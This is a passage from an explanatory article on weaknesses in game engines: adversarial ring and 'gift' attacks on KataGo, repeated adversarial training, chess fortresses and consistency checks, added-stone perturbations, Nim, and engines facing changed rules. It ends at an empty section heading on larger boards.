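One sentence is enough to explain the ring trick to a Go player: if your stones are closing into a ring, capture the stones inside before your opponent captures the ring. The player should then be safe from rings of any size. Developers can't explain the trick to an engine like KataGo this way, so they have to train it on examples. If it has learned the general point from them, it should also be safe from rings it hasn't seen.

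Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: KataGo networks that had trained on ring positions, another network that they put through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and an engine that they built on a different type of network. Newly trained adversaries beat all three.

Some researchers call an engine human-robust if an ordinary player couldn't rescue it from its blunders. Imagine an observer who knows how a game will go and can replace the engine with a competent player at any moment, without telling the player what is coming. The engine fails if the player would consistently and deliberately get a much better result. The word "deliberately" excludes lucky habits. For example, some beginners rush to capture stones that are already dead, which happens to defuse the trap, but they stop once they learn that such moves are wasteful.

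By this standard, an engine may lose to a stronger player but not to a trick that an ordinary player would see through. Tseng and colleagues judge that none of their engines meets the standard, because an amateur could find the right defence almost every time. They base this on their analysis of the positions, not on a trial with amateurs.

### Ring positions in KataGo's training

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using handwritten ring positions as the starting point for about 0.08% of its self-play games. They added more positions as Go players found new kinds of ring, and the share grew to a few tenths of a per cent. Based on the training run's average of about 51 training positions per game, very roughly 14,000 to 50,000 games started from ring positions in the first year.

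With the extra training games, KataGo learned to beat the original adversary, which had won every game against KataGo without search. By May 2023, a KataGo network without search was beating that adversary in 94.1% of games, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. But when the researchers resumed the adversary's training against this network, the adversary won 47% of games against it at 4,096 visits.

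Tseng and colleagues then trained that adversary further against later networks. It won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536, though that network is superhuman at about 64 visits. In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from these games to the network's training, and by May the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen to 3%.

Another adversary, which makes KataGo form a larger, oblong ring, then won 75% of its games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536 visits. Adapting it from an earlier adversary took the equivalent of 293 days on one graphics processor, compared with about 41,500 days for training the KataGo network.

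The added positions seemed to narrow the weakness for a while. The adversary that beat the December network used almost the same arrangement of stones inside the ring every time. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, needed more than 20 attempts to copy this attack by hand against KataGo at 512 visits. He succeeded by disguising the last threat to the ring as an ordinary attempt to capture other valuable stones. The larger ring was much easier to copy, and with it he beat the same network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

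### The gift of two stones

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't involve a ring, called the "gift" attack. KataGo adds a stone to one that is already in danger and lets the adversary capture both, gaining nothing in return. The December 2023 network lost 91% of its games to this attack at 512 visits.

The table shows a simplified version on three neighbouring points, x, y and z, beside an adversary group that ought to die.

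| Move | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gift | Empty | KataGo | Empty |
| KataGo plays at z | Empty | KataGo | KataGo |
| The adversary plays at x and captures two stones | Adversary | Empty | Empty |
| KataGo tries to recapture at y | Empty | KataGo | Empty |

The recapture would restore the board as it was before the gift. The ordinary ko rule allows this, because it forbids only a return to the position just before the opponent's last move. Positional superko forbids repeating any earlier board position, so KataGo has to play elsewhere, and the adversary uses the space to make an eye and save its group.

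The project page *Positional adversarial training* describes a game in which KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. KataGo began offering gifts at move 206, and the first ones were harmless. Once the adversary made an eye at the top of the board, another gift there would revive a dead group, and KataGo offered one at move 344. It made the same mistake on the left at move 366, which decided the game.

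Even without superko, KataGo would have gained nothing from the gift. The recapture would have put the board back as it was, with the adversary to move, as if KataGo had passed. In the forum discussion of *Beyond the Board*, Wu, KataGo's developer, suggested that the network makes such a move because similar shapes are fairly common in real games, where the moves usually come in a different order and the gift is harmless. The choice of superko rule matters in fewer than one position in a thousand, so the network may have learned to ignore it.

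Wu also found that the network's predictions in these positions didn't change with the superko rule, even though that rule determines whether KataGo can recapture.

This is more direct evidence about knowledge of the rules than the ring attack. The capture rule is the same in every game KataGo plays, but its training varied the ko rules and gave the network the current one as an input. Another input marks moves that superko forbids, but it presumably comes too late to prevent the gift, since the recapture isn't illegal until the adversary has taken the two stones. KataGo's code applies superko correctly, but its network evaluates these positions as if the rule made no difference.

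Many amateurs would probably be unsure about superko too, because they seldom need it. But most would avoid the gift, since they could see it gains nothing.

Search corrects this mistake more easily than it corrects the misjudgement of rings, because the consequences are only two or three moves away. The adversary's win rate drops sharply beyond 1,024 visits. Pelrine carried out the attack by hand against KataGo at one visit, but failed at 256 and 512. After the developers added gift positions to the training, the adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues did not train a new gift adversary against that network, so KataGo may have learned how superko works here, or it may have learned only which shapes to avoid.

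### Nine rounds of attack and defence

A few tenths of a per cent of the training games may have been too few, so Tseng and colleagues gave the undefended 2022 network far more practice. It played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. When its results stopped improving, the adversary trained against the new network. They repeated this cycle for nine rounds.

In each round, the network soon won more than 95% of its games against the current adversary at 256 visits, and it continued to beat the earlier ones. But it rarely reached 100%, even though the adversaries played badly in every other respect.

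Every new adversary still used a ring. Some put a very large group inside it, some a tiny one, and some built ko fights into the inner group. The ninth used only 600 visits per move, yet it won 59% of its games against the final network at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. A copy of the network with equal search would win half. The researchers found that their strongest adversaries won more often than a copy of the engine with a fixed, small amount of search would.

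They also trained an adversary that had not taken part in the nine rounds. It started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet discovered rings, but it still found a ring attack. It leaves many of its own stones in atari, where KataGo could capture them on the next move. It also leads KataGo to link parts of the ring with bamboo joints, which are two pairs of stones facing each other across a gap one point wide. An opponent normally can't cut a bamboo joint, because if they take one of the two points in the gap, the defender takes the other.

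Near the end, the adversary threatens to cut one of these joints. KataGo could save the ring by capturing a stone in atari, but it fills the gap to keep the joint connected. This uses up one of the ring's last liberties, and the adversary captures the whole ring on the next move. The "atari" attack won 81% of games at 512 visits, with less than 5% as much training as the network it beat. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, so more search was a good defence.

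Wu thinks the kind of ring an adversary ends up using is largely arbitrary. The search for an attack ends once one works, and many would work. The ring may be large or small, its eye may be large, small or missing, and the group inside may be alive, dead or undecided. Wu lists about ten such features. Ten features with only two options each would give 1,024 combinations, and nine rounds of training could cover only a few of them.

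A person doesn't need to practise each combination, because the same advice covers them all. But the network does seem to apply some of what it learns from one ring to others. The adversary that had beaten KataGo's December 2023 network won only 5% of its games against the nine-round network, which had never played against it. The ninth adversary, by contrast, won 36% of its games against the December network at 4,096 visits. Practice against more varied rings gave some protection against unfamiliar ones, but not enough to stop an adversary trained to find a gap.

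### A transformer with the same weakness

The transformer engine that Tseng and colleagues built also lost to ring attacks. This is a fair test only if the engine was strong, and the project page *Vision transformer* reports that it won two of three games against professionals. Pelrine then beat it with a ring attack when it was playing at 65,536 visits, and found this easier than his other attacks on the defended engines.

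The transformer was still highly vulnerable on 13×13 boards, where it should have done better if its 16 layers were too few to judge a large ring. With more self-play, it became stronger against ordinary opponents but easier for the original adversary to beat, as did a small convolutional network that the researchers trained for comparison.

In the forum discussion, the writer Gwern, who had earlier suspected that convolution caused the weakness, accepted that this was apparently wrong but noted that the attack on the transformer looked different. Wu replied that it was still a ring attack.

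The transformer's one loss to a professional was to Ryan Li, who beat it after it misplayed the "flying dagger", the corner sequence that KataGo handled badly until its developers added positions from it to the training. The transformer trained without those positions and seems to have developed the same weakness. In the rematch, Li agreed to avoid the sequence and lost.

### Self-play or narrow data?

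Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which an engine meets only opponents that think as it does. Game theorists measure the resulting risk by a strategy's exploitability. In a game that gives both sides equal chances, the exploitability of a strategy $\pi$ is

$$e(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}u(\pi',\pi)$$

where $u(\pi',\pi)$ is the average result of an opponent $\pi'$ against it, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Suppose someone plays rock half the time in rock-paper-scissors, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against a copy of themselves they win as often as they lose. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.25.

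In rock-paper-scissors, a player that learns by responding to its own habits might switch from rock to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. It could repeat this cycle forever without finding the only strategy that nobody can exploit, which is to choose each move at random a third of the time. In Go, nobody can compute the most an opponent could gain on average against a given player, but a trained adversary gives a lower bound. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, an adversary that wins 56% of its games shows that the maximum is at least 0.12.

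When the original attack on KataGo became public, a critic wrote on Twitter that researchers in multi-agent systems had known for decades that simple self-play can produce exploitable players, and had developed better methods. The KataGo researchers replied that specialists might well not be surprised, but that most machine-learning experts they had consulted expected the attack to fail. They added that self-play was still widely used and that its limits ought to be common knowledge.

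The critic was right about the theory, but it implies only that some opponent may be able to exploit an engine trained by self-play. It doesn't imply that the opponent could be worse than an amateur, or that a person could learn the exploit and use it by hand.

Tseng and colleagues suggest two of those better methods for Go but did not test them. One, called PSRO, keeps a growing population of players and trains each new one against a mixture of the others. The other, DeepNash, approximates an unexploitable strategy and has worked in the board game Stratego.

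Wu puts more weight on rings being rarer in self-play than ordinary fights between large groups. The two explanations overlap, since an engine encounters so few rings partly because it plays only against itself.

Scarce data can't fully explain the difference between engines and people, though. Human players rarely see large rings either, and most have played far fewer games than KataGo, but they can apply what they know about capturing stones to the first large ring they see.

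### What the defences achieved

The defences made KataGo harder to beat. The original adversary won 97% of its games against the undefended network at 4,096 visits, and none of the later ring attacks did as well against KataGo at that level of search.

| Defended network | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins at 65,536 visits | Adversary's training as a share of the network's |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
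| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | 59% | 42% | 26% |

For each adversary, the last column includes the training of the earlier adversaries it was developed from. An attacker could always repeat KataGo's whole training and win half the games with the copy, so winning half never requires more than 100% of KataGo's training.

FAR AI's summary, *Beyond the Board*, says that the new attacks took more computation than the attack on undefended KataGo. Training the original adversary took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on one graphics processor, compared with about 3,700 for the one that beat the May 2024 network and 7,300 for the ninth adversary. But KataGo's own training had also grown, so the adversary that beat the May 2024 network used slightly less than 10% of the computation used to train its target, compared with 10%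 for the original adversary.

Defending against a known attack took much less computation than finding a new one. Over the nine rounds, training the network took 282 processor-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. The defence reduced KataGo's ordinary strength only a little. At 4,096 visits, the final network was 107 Elo points weaker than the one it started from, so it would win about 35% of games against it.

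These figures don't rule out fixing the weakness. If researchers could find attacks more easily, they could train KataGo on hundreds of kinds of ring, and eventually there might be none left to exploit. They could also let the engine keep learning, as a person would, while someone attacks it. Either approach might produce an engine that never loses to a ring. But training on hundreds of kinds of ring would still be very different from learning from the friend's one sentence of advice.

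### KataGo in 2026

KataGo itself has since moved to transformers. Version 1.17.0, released on 29 July 2026, was the first official version to support them, and the developers added the first transformers to the main training run on 25 August. KataGo's training site describes them as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models and lists one as its strongest network. In September, the developers reported that training problems were probably still holding the transformers back.

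AI Sensei is a Go analysis service that uses KataGo. Its notice *Transformers are here* reports "fewer misreads in complicated fights", but gives no figures and doesn't mention rings.

Nobody appears to have published a test of these networks against a newly trained adversary. They may well do better than Tseng and colleagues' transformer, which hadn't trained on ring positions. KataGo's transformers have presumably learned from the main run's data, which has included such positions since 2022, although the developers haven't announced on the site whether they are still adding them. But the networks of December 2023 and May 2024 had also trained on ring positions, and new adversaries beat both. A useful test would require training an adversary against the current network, because a win over the 2022 adversary would show only that KataGo can handle the rings it has already seen.

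## Tests on unusual positions with no trained opponent

Researchers can test how an engine handles an odd position without training an adversary. They set up the position on the board, under the usual rules, and look at the engine's evaluation or its next move. These tests are easy to run and repeat, but the researchers choose the positions, and they have rarely given people the same task.

### Fortresses and Penrose's position

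In chess, a fortress is a position in which one side has much less material but the other side cannot break through, so the game is a draw. People usually recognise a fortress by noticing that nothing can get through, whereas an engine that searches move by move finds only that there is no breakthrough within the moves it has searched.

The best-known example comes from Roger Penrose, a mathematician and physicist who has argued that human understanding is not purely a matter of computation. It is White's turn. White has a king on e2 and pawns on a2, b3, c4 and c6. Black has a king on a6, a queen on a5, rooks on a4 and b5, bishops on e5, f4 and g3, and pawns on a3, a7, b4, b6 and c5. The position is a draw, for these reasons:

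1. Black's queen and rooks can't move, because Black's own pieces and pawns surround them.
2. Black's pawns have no moves either. The only empty square next to Black's king is b7, which White's pawn on c6 attacks.
3. That leaves the three bishops, which all move on dark squares. White's pawns all stand on light squares, so the bishops can never capture them, and they can't check a king that stays on light squares.
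4. White's king has plenty of room to step diagonally from one light square to another, so White never has to move a pawn. After 50 moves each, White can claim a draw.

White can still lose by capturing a rook, which would let Black's other pieces out.

Once a player sees that only the bishops and White's king need to move, little is left to calculate. Three identical bishops can stand on the 32 dark squares in 4,960 ways, and the king has at most 32 light squares, so there are fewer than 160,000 arrangements with either side to move. A commenter in the forum thread *Penrose Puzzle* estimated that a program could solve this reduced game in about a tenth of a second. An ordinary chess search doesn't make this reduction; it starts from the whole board, with the 50-move limit 100 turns away.

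According to Penrose's explanation, quoted in Futility Closet's *Black and White* (2020), the engine Fritz looked 20 moves ahead and evaluated the position as winning for Black. But Fritz and Stockfish played the right moves and drew. The position therefore tests an engine's evaluation and hardly tests its play.

ChessBase's *On human and computer intelligence in chess (with solution!)* offers a harder test. White is far behind and has to give up a bishop with check, then push one pawn after another until the pawns lock the whole board. Engines of the time chose a different move and lost.

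How well people do is less clear. The Penrose Institute, quoted in ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness*, said that an average player should be able to see that a draw is possible, but this was an expectation rather than a measurement.

### A varied team of AlphaZero players

Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) collected 53 positions of this kind in *Diversifying AI*, including Penrose's, many variations on it and other fortresses. They scored a loss as 0, a draw as 0.5 and a win as 1, and counted a position as solved if the engine's evaluation after a search was within 0.25 of the correct value.

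They also trained a team of ten AlphaZero players within one network, using an extra input that selects the player. Nine of the players earned an additional reward for placing their pieces differently from the others, while the tenth was trained only to win. In total, the team played as many training games as a single AlphaZero.

| Engine | Search per position | Positions solved |
|---|---|---:|
| Stockfish 8 | 20 minutes | 32% |
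| AlphaZero | 100 million simulations | 45% |
| AlphaZero team, one answer chosen | 100 million simulations per player | 50% |
| AlphaZero team, any player correct | 100 million simulations per player | 55% |
| Stockfish 15 | 20 minutes | 57% |
| Crystal 4.1 | 20 minutes | 58% |

The team solved 29 positions, counting any that at least one player got right, while the single AlphaZero solved 24. But picking out the correct player requires knowing the answer. When the researchers chose a player using only the search results, the team solved about 26, no more than its tenth player solved alone. Variety helped more on 200 hard puzzles from a computer chess forum, where the same method of choosing raised the score from 66% to 78%.

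Zahavy and colleagues then let a smaller version of AlphaZero start half of its self-play games from the puzzle positions, without giving it the solutions. It then solved 96% of the 53 positions. They report its earlier score as 4% in one place and 41% in another, but the gain is large either way. The result counts against the idea that such positions are beyond computation, since the program learned to evaluate them by trial and error.

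Its learning was narrow, however. When the researchers trained it on 36 positions picked at random, it solved 15 of the other 17, most of which were close relatives of positions it had practised. When they held back Penrose's position and all its variations, it solved only 2 of 17, although it had practised on other blocked positions. A person who understood why one blocked position is a draw would probably recognise the next one more often than that.

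Stockfish's errors on these positions also follow a pattern. Zahavy and colleagues tested a web version of the engine, not at full strength, on variations of Penrose's position. It correctly evaluated the position as a draw with one black bishop but not with two, although the second bishop can't get through either. The evaluation seems to depend on how much material Black has, even when Black can't use it.

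### Fortresses in current engines

Engines still misjudge some fortresses. In an April 2025 game described in a Spectator column, Stockfish evaluated its position against Leela Chess Zero as almost certainly winning. Leela then gave up its queen to set up a fortress that, according to the column, people can easily see. Stockfish moved its pieces around for another 32 moves without breaking through, though it won the match overall.

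One game can't show how often this happens, and Zahavy and colleagues tested versions of Stockfish that are now several years old. But the weakness might last because of how Stockfish is developed. *Generalisation isn't actually that important* explains that changes to Stockfish have to pass a test of playing strength in games against itself. Fortresses are rare, so code to detect them has not improved its play enough to justify the extra complexity. Crystal, a version of Stockfish built to solve puzzles, includes such code. With two minutes per position, Crystal solved 54% of the 53 positions and Stockfish 15 solved 42%.

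The weakness therefore reflects developers' priorities as well as engines' limits. If developers cared mainly about judging fortresses, they could probably build an engine that judged them well but played slightly worse.

### Two boards that should get the same evaluation

When an engine is stronger than any person, it is hard to show that one of its evaluations is wrong. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) avoided this problem by looking for contradictions. If two positions must have the same value and the engine evaluates them very differently, at least one evaluation is wrong.

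Chess pawns move in only one direction, but every other piece moves the same way however the board is turned, so rotating a position without pawns or castling rights can't change who should win. Neither can swapping the colours of a whole position or playing the only legal move. An engine's evaluation should also stay about the same after it plays the move it considers best.

Fluri and colleagues tested version 0.29 of Leela Chess Zero with 400 visits per position. They generated random positions without pawns for the tests that rotated or reflected the board, and took middlegame positions from master games for the other tests. The table shows how often two evaluations, each on a scale from −1 to +1, differed.

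| Change | Positions | Differed by over 0.1 | Differed by over 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Playing the recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the colours | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

In one master game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to zero because White could force checkmate. This is an ordinary oversight. After the move, the engine searches the replies with 400 new visits and may find one it had missed, much as a person notices a blunder just after playing it.

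The rotated boards are better evidence about what the network has learned, because only the position's orientation changes and the engine has the same amount of search each time. Apparently the network has not fully learned that orientation doesn't matter when there are no pawns. Learning this would have helped it little in training, because positions without pawns are rare in real games and random ones are rarer still.

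Eight times as much search reduced the number of contradictions by a factor of three to about seven. At 1,600 visits, a program that repeatedly altered positions to make the contradictions worse found up to nine times as many serious cases as random sampling. Stockfish contradicted itself too, though its scores aren't directly comparable with Leela's.

No one tested people on the same 200,000 boards. A grandmaster who evaluated an unusual arrangement of pieces and then saw it rotated a few days later might well give a different answer, probably more often than Leela does. But a person shown both boards together could see that they were equivalent and correct one of the answers. Leela can't do this because it evaluates each board separately and has no way to compare them.

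### Two pointless stones in Go

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, looked for simple mistakes by Go engines by adding one or two stones to positions from real games. They placed the stones inside territory that already belonged to one of the players, and used a stronger KataGo, with 800 simulations, to check that the stones hardly changed either side's chance of winning. The attack succeeded if the engine being tested then chose a move that cut its chance of winning by at least 50 percentage points, even though its original move was still good.

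In one example, KataGo with 50 simulations could kill a large white group. After the researchers added two irrelevant stones, it saved four of its own stones instead and let the group live.

Lan and colleagues found such a mistake in all 19 of the AlphaGo Zero self-play games they tested when they added two stones and the engine ran up to 25 simulations. At 50 simulations, they found mistakes in 13 games with two added stones and in only four with one. They give no success rates for longer searches, although they show one mistake by an engine running 100 simulations. That is still fewer than the 128 visits at which Wang and colleagues estimated that an earlier KataGo network became superhuman.

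The success rate of 13 in 19 makes KataGo seem easier to confuse than it is, because the program could try any position in a game and many pairs of stones, and it needed only one failure. At 50 simulations, it tested the engine about 90,000 times per game on average. Very roughly, KataGo failed once in every 130,000 attempts.

The way the stones were added is also open to objection. KataGo's network receives the last few moves as well as the current board, and the researchers entered the extra stones as the latest moves. The input therefore represented a game in which strong players had each just wasted a turn. In self-play, the opponent's last move is usually a good clue to where the important fight is.

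In the example with the large white group, the network found the right move without search when Lan and colleagues gave it a more natural last move. They also averaged the network's move probabilities over two orders of the same moves. This reduced the attack's success rate against the network alone from 84% to 58% with one added stone, and from 100% to 89% with two. So the move history explains some of the failures, but probably not all.

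Three amateurs, ranked from 2 kyu to 5 dan, checked 100 of the examples. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of the examples. They could also tell that the engine's move was wrong in every case where it had played without search, but in only 70% of cases where it had searched. They could see the correct move, so this shows that people can recognise most of the mistakes but doesn't show that they would have avoided making them.

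A person can walk up to a game in progress and suggest a sensible move without knowing the previous moves. An engine that depends on the move order has learned patterns in how games usually go, which a player who understood the board would not need.

### Ladders and the flying dagger

Some older weaknesses have disappeared because developers dealt with them directly. One involved ladders, which are among the first things people learn in Go. In a ladder, one player threatens to capture a stone, the other extends it to gain a liberty, and the attacker threatens again from the other side, so the chase zigzags across the board. If it reaches the edge, the attacker captures the whole chain, but if it runs into another of the defender's stones, the chain usually escapes.

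A beginner can read a ladder by following its diagonal with a finger to see what is at the end. An engine may have to search dozens of moves ahead, or its network has to connect a stone in one corner with a fight in the opposite one. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, learned ladders surprisingly late in its training. Wu solved the problem in KataGo by writing code that works out ladders exactly and gives the network the answer as an input, so part of KataGo's skill at ladders comes from that code rather than from training.

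The flying dagger, the corner sequence that KataGo's developers had to add to its training, was a different kind of weakness. The sequence, named after the professional Mi Yuting, has many branches, and one wrong move can lose the corner. People have to study it too, and most amateurs would quickly go wrong. Lan and colleagues make a similar point about the brilliant moves that a network overlooks, which most people would also miss. Failing at the flying dagger suggests a gap in an engine's opening knowledge, whereas failing at ladders suggests that the engine has missed something basic.

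### Nim

Nim is far simpler than Go or chess. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The winning strategy is to write the heap sizes in binary and always leave an even number of ones in every column. One example position has heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9.

| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
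| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Three columns have an odd total. The only winning move is to take seven counters from the last heap, which leaves 2 (0010 in binary) and makes every total even.

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program to play Nim. In one position, its network gave a probability of 97.4% to taking eight counters, a losing move. After more than four million simulations, the search had tried the winning move only about nine times. Yet from the starting position, with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the same network gave the winning move a probability of 97.9%.

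Zhou and Riis call a player a champion if it gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, and an expert if it finds the best move in any legal position. A champion can win by steering games towards positions it knows.

With five heaps, the value network learned to identify the winner in about 90% of positions. With six heaps, it was right in a little over 60%, and with seven it did about as well as random guessing. Accuracy fell even though search during training increased from 50 simulations a move with five heaps to 100 with seven.

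Nim is difficult for a network because, if you cover one heap, the others may tell you nothing about who is winning. In chess or Go, half the board usually gives you some idea, so a network can start with a rough guess and improve it, which may not be possible in Nim.

To check this explanation, Zhou and Riis changed the game so that each player owned certain heaps and could take counters only from those. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, and the program learned it within ten rounds of training. For ordinary five-heap Nim, they also replaced the network with a lookup table. The table chose the right move about twice as often as the network, but it was no better at predicting the winner.

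These experiments support the explanation, but they don't show that self-play can't learn Nim. The network was small, and Zhou and Riis say they did not set out to prove the task impossible. Comparing the program with people also needs care, because the program had to discover the binary rule. Anyone can apply the rule once they have heard it, but most people who play Nim without being told it probably never discover it.

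The final version of the study appeared in the journal *Machine Learning*, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Søren Riis and Bei Zhou show AI's game-playing still has flaws* (2026). Riis has since made the task easier by also giving the network the previous position, which he demonstrates on the web page *NIM*. The network can then learn to respond to the opponent's last change instead of working out the whole board.

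Suppose every binary column had an even number of 1s before the opponent reduced a heap from 3 to 1. That heap went from 11 to 01, so only the twos column is now odd, whatever is in the other heaps. The network can therefore choose a reply from the change alone. This shortcut helps it play well without applying the general rule, but it works only if every column was even before the opponent's move.

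### What search can repair

Search works best when a mistake can be proved within a few moves and the network assigns the right moves a reasonable probability. Zhou and Riis describe a chess position in which White can force checkmate in two moves by sacrificing the queen. Leela's network gave the sacrifice a probability of only 16%, but the search found the checkmate after 15 visits.

In another position, White had a forced checkmate in five. The network gave the correct first move almost the same probability, about 17%, but Leela still had not found the checkmate after a million visits. According to Zhou and Riis, a traditional alpha–beta search would find it almost instantly, because it doesn't use a policy network to choose which moves to examine.

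Fortresses are hard for both kinds of search for a different reason. No winning move exists, so the search only goes through long series of moves that achieve nothing. Stockfish 15 solved 42% of the 53 blocked positions with two minutes each and 57% with 20 minutes each. More time therefore helps a little, but a person who sees why a position is locked doesn't need it.

An isolated mistake is weak evidence about whether a player understands the game, especially if a program had to search thousands of positions to find it. A player who badly misjudged one position in 10,000 could still beat everyone, but would make about 20 such errors in 200,000 positions.

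A mistake is more informative if someone can predict where it will happen again. Fluri and colleagues found contradictions in Leela's evaluations, but they had to search for them, and there is no simple description of which boards will cause one. Errors on the ring-shaped groups that adversaries exploit in Go are easier to predict, and so are errors on fortresses in chess. For example, if the stronger side gets another bishop that can't break through the fortress, Stockfish may change its evaluation from a draw to a win.

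## What happens when the rules change

Ring-shaped groups and fortresses are rare, but they occur under the rules the engine was trained on. Changing a rule makes some of the engine's knowledge false. How well it then plays depends mostly on whether its developers retrain it under the new rules or give the network an input that identifies the rules in force. If they do neither, the network will keep evaluating positions by the old rules, because nothing in its training required it to learn any others.

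### Training AlphaZero again for each variant

Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, used AlphaZero to find out what chess would be like under different rules. They trained it from scratch for each of nine small rule changes, using the same settings. Each run had a million training steps of 4,096 positions. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, studied the resulting games.

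The table shows how often AlphaZero drew against itself in 10,000 games at one second per move and 1,000 games at one minute per move. The last two columns give estimates of how many pawns a knight and a rook are worth.

| Game | What changes | Draws at 1 second | Draws at 1 minute | Knight | Rook |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary chess | Nothing | 88.2% | 97.9% | 3.05 | 5.63 |
| No castling | Nobody may castle | 84.4% | 96.8% | 2.97 | 5.02 |
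| Late castling | Nobody may castle in the first ten moves | 90.0% | 98.5% | 3.14 | 5.37 |
| Pawn one square | Pawns never move two squares | 88.9% | 98.8% | 2.95 | 5.36 |
| Stalemate wins | A player who forces stalemate wins | 86.1% | 97.1% | 2.95 | 4.76 |
| Torpedo | Pawns may move two squares from anywhere | 71.9% | 89.4% | 2.25 | 3.58 |
| Semi-torpedo | Pawns may also move two squares from their third rank | 81.0% | 96.4% | 2.72 | 4.69 |
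| Pawn-back | Pawns may step back, as far as their starting rank | 91.6% | 99.0% | 2.65 | 4.67 |
| Pawn-sideways | Pawns may also step sideways | 88.2% | 98.0% | 1.80 | 2.99 |
| Self-capture | Players may capture their own pieces | 87.8% | 98.1% | 3.10 | 5.34 |

To estimate the piece values, the researchers predicted the result of each game from the number of pieces alone:

$$g(s)=\tanh\!\left(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{d}(s)\right)$$

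Here $\mathbf{d}(s)$ lists how many more pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens the player to move has than the opponent, along with a constant, and $\mathbf{w}$ holds weights fitted to the results of AlphaZero's games. Dividing a piece's weight by the pawn's weight gives the piece's value in pawns. For ordinary chess, the results are close to the values beginners learn, which are 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen.

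Giving up a knight for two pawns therefore loses about one pawn's worth of material in ordinary chess, but gains about 0.2 of a pawn when pawns can move sideways. AlphaZero often made such exchanges in that version of the game, and it moved a pawn sideways at least once in 99.6% of games.

Tomašev and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, reusing only the learning method and its settings. The experiment is good evidence that the method is general, because nothing in it depends on castling or on how pawns move, but it is no evidence that a network trained on chess has learned anything that would help it play torpedo chess. It is also uncertain how well the new engines played. There were no other strong players to test them against, so the researchers assumed the engines were about equally strong because the rule changes were small.

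The researchers did compare what the different policy networks would play in the opening. They took typical openings $s$ from the no-castling network, $p$, and measured how much less likely the ordinary chess network, $q$, was to choose them:

$$D=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p}\left[\log p(s)-\log q(s)\right]$$

$D$ was 13.19, so the ordinary network typically gave these openings about 530,000 times less probability. Over an opening of 20 half-moves, that is a factor of only about two per half-move, and a search would still try such moves often. For the game in which stalemate wins, $D$ was 2.50, or a factor of 12 for the whole opening. That rule hardly affects openings, so some of the difference may come from training two networks separately.

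An outdated value network could do more harm. In an opening called the Chigorin Defence, White won 20% of AlphaZero's fast games of ordinary chess and 72% of its fast games of a variant in which pawns can move sideways. The position after the opening is the same in both versions, so a value network that has no information about the rule must badly misjudge it in at least one of them.

After retraining, AlphaZero also still chose moves only for their effect on the result. In the variant where stalemate wins, 37% of the decisive games ended in stalemate, partly because AlphaZero often stalemated an opponent it could have checkmated. Most people would presumably prefer the checkmate. In the self-capture variant, it occasionally captured its own queen, mostly when it was winning anyway.

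### Rules as inputs to KataGo's network

KataGo uses one network for many rulesets because training a new one for each would take a lot of computation. In Wu's original design, the network received 18 grids describing the board and ten numbers describing the state of the game. Five of the numbers recorded recent passes. The others gave the komi, the ko rule, whether players could capture their own stones by suicide, and a value calculated from the komi and board size. One of the grids marked which points were on the board, so the same network could play on any size from 9×9 to 19×19.

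The training games covered these possibilities unevenly. For most of the main run, half the games were on 19×19 boards, about 9% on 18×18 boards and just under 1% on 9×9 boards. Komi was usually between 4 and 10, but in 5% of games Wu drew it from a much wider range. Half the games allowed suicide, and two versions of superko were equally common.

Unlike an explanation, an input of this kind has no meaning for the network at first. The network learns to use the number for komi only because komi affects who wins. If Black finishes seven points ahead on the board, Black wins with a komi of 6.5 and loses with a komi of 7.5, so a network that didn't use the komi would often predict the wrong winner. The superko rule rarely decides a game, which may be why KataGo's network didn't account for it in the "gift" positions. Developers can convey a rule through an input only if the rule has affected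 results often enough in training.

KataGo's neural network has no input for a completely new rule. One programmer planned to change which points on the board count as neighbours, and expected to edit only the code that looks them up. KataGo's developer, posting as lightvector in *Question about KataGo*, replied that the network would have "serious issues" even if the ordinary code handled the new rules correctly. Liberties, eyes and captures depend on which points are neighbours, so almost everything the network had learned about them would be unreliable.

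Other changes are so slight that a network trained under the old rules should still play well. Many Chinese tournaments forbid a manoeuvre called "sending two, returning one", which can repeat a position forever. According to the notes to KataGo's rules, a network trained under the simple ko rule should work without modification under this ban, because the best move is almost always the same with or without it.

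### Boards larger than any in training

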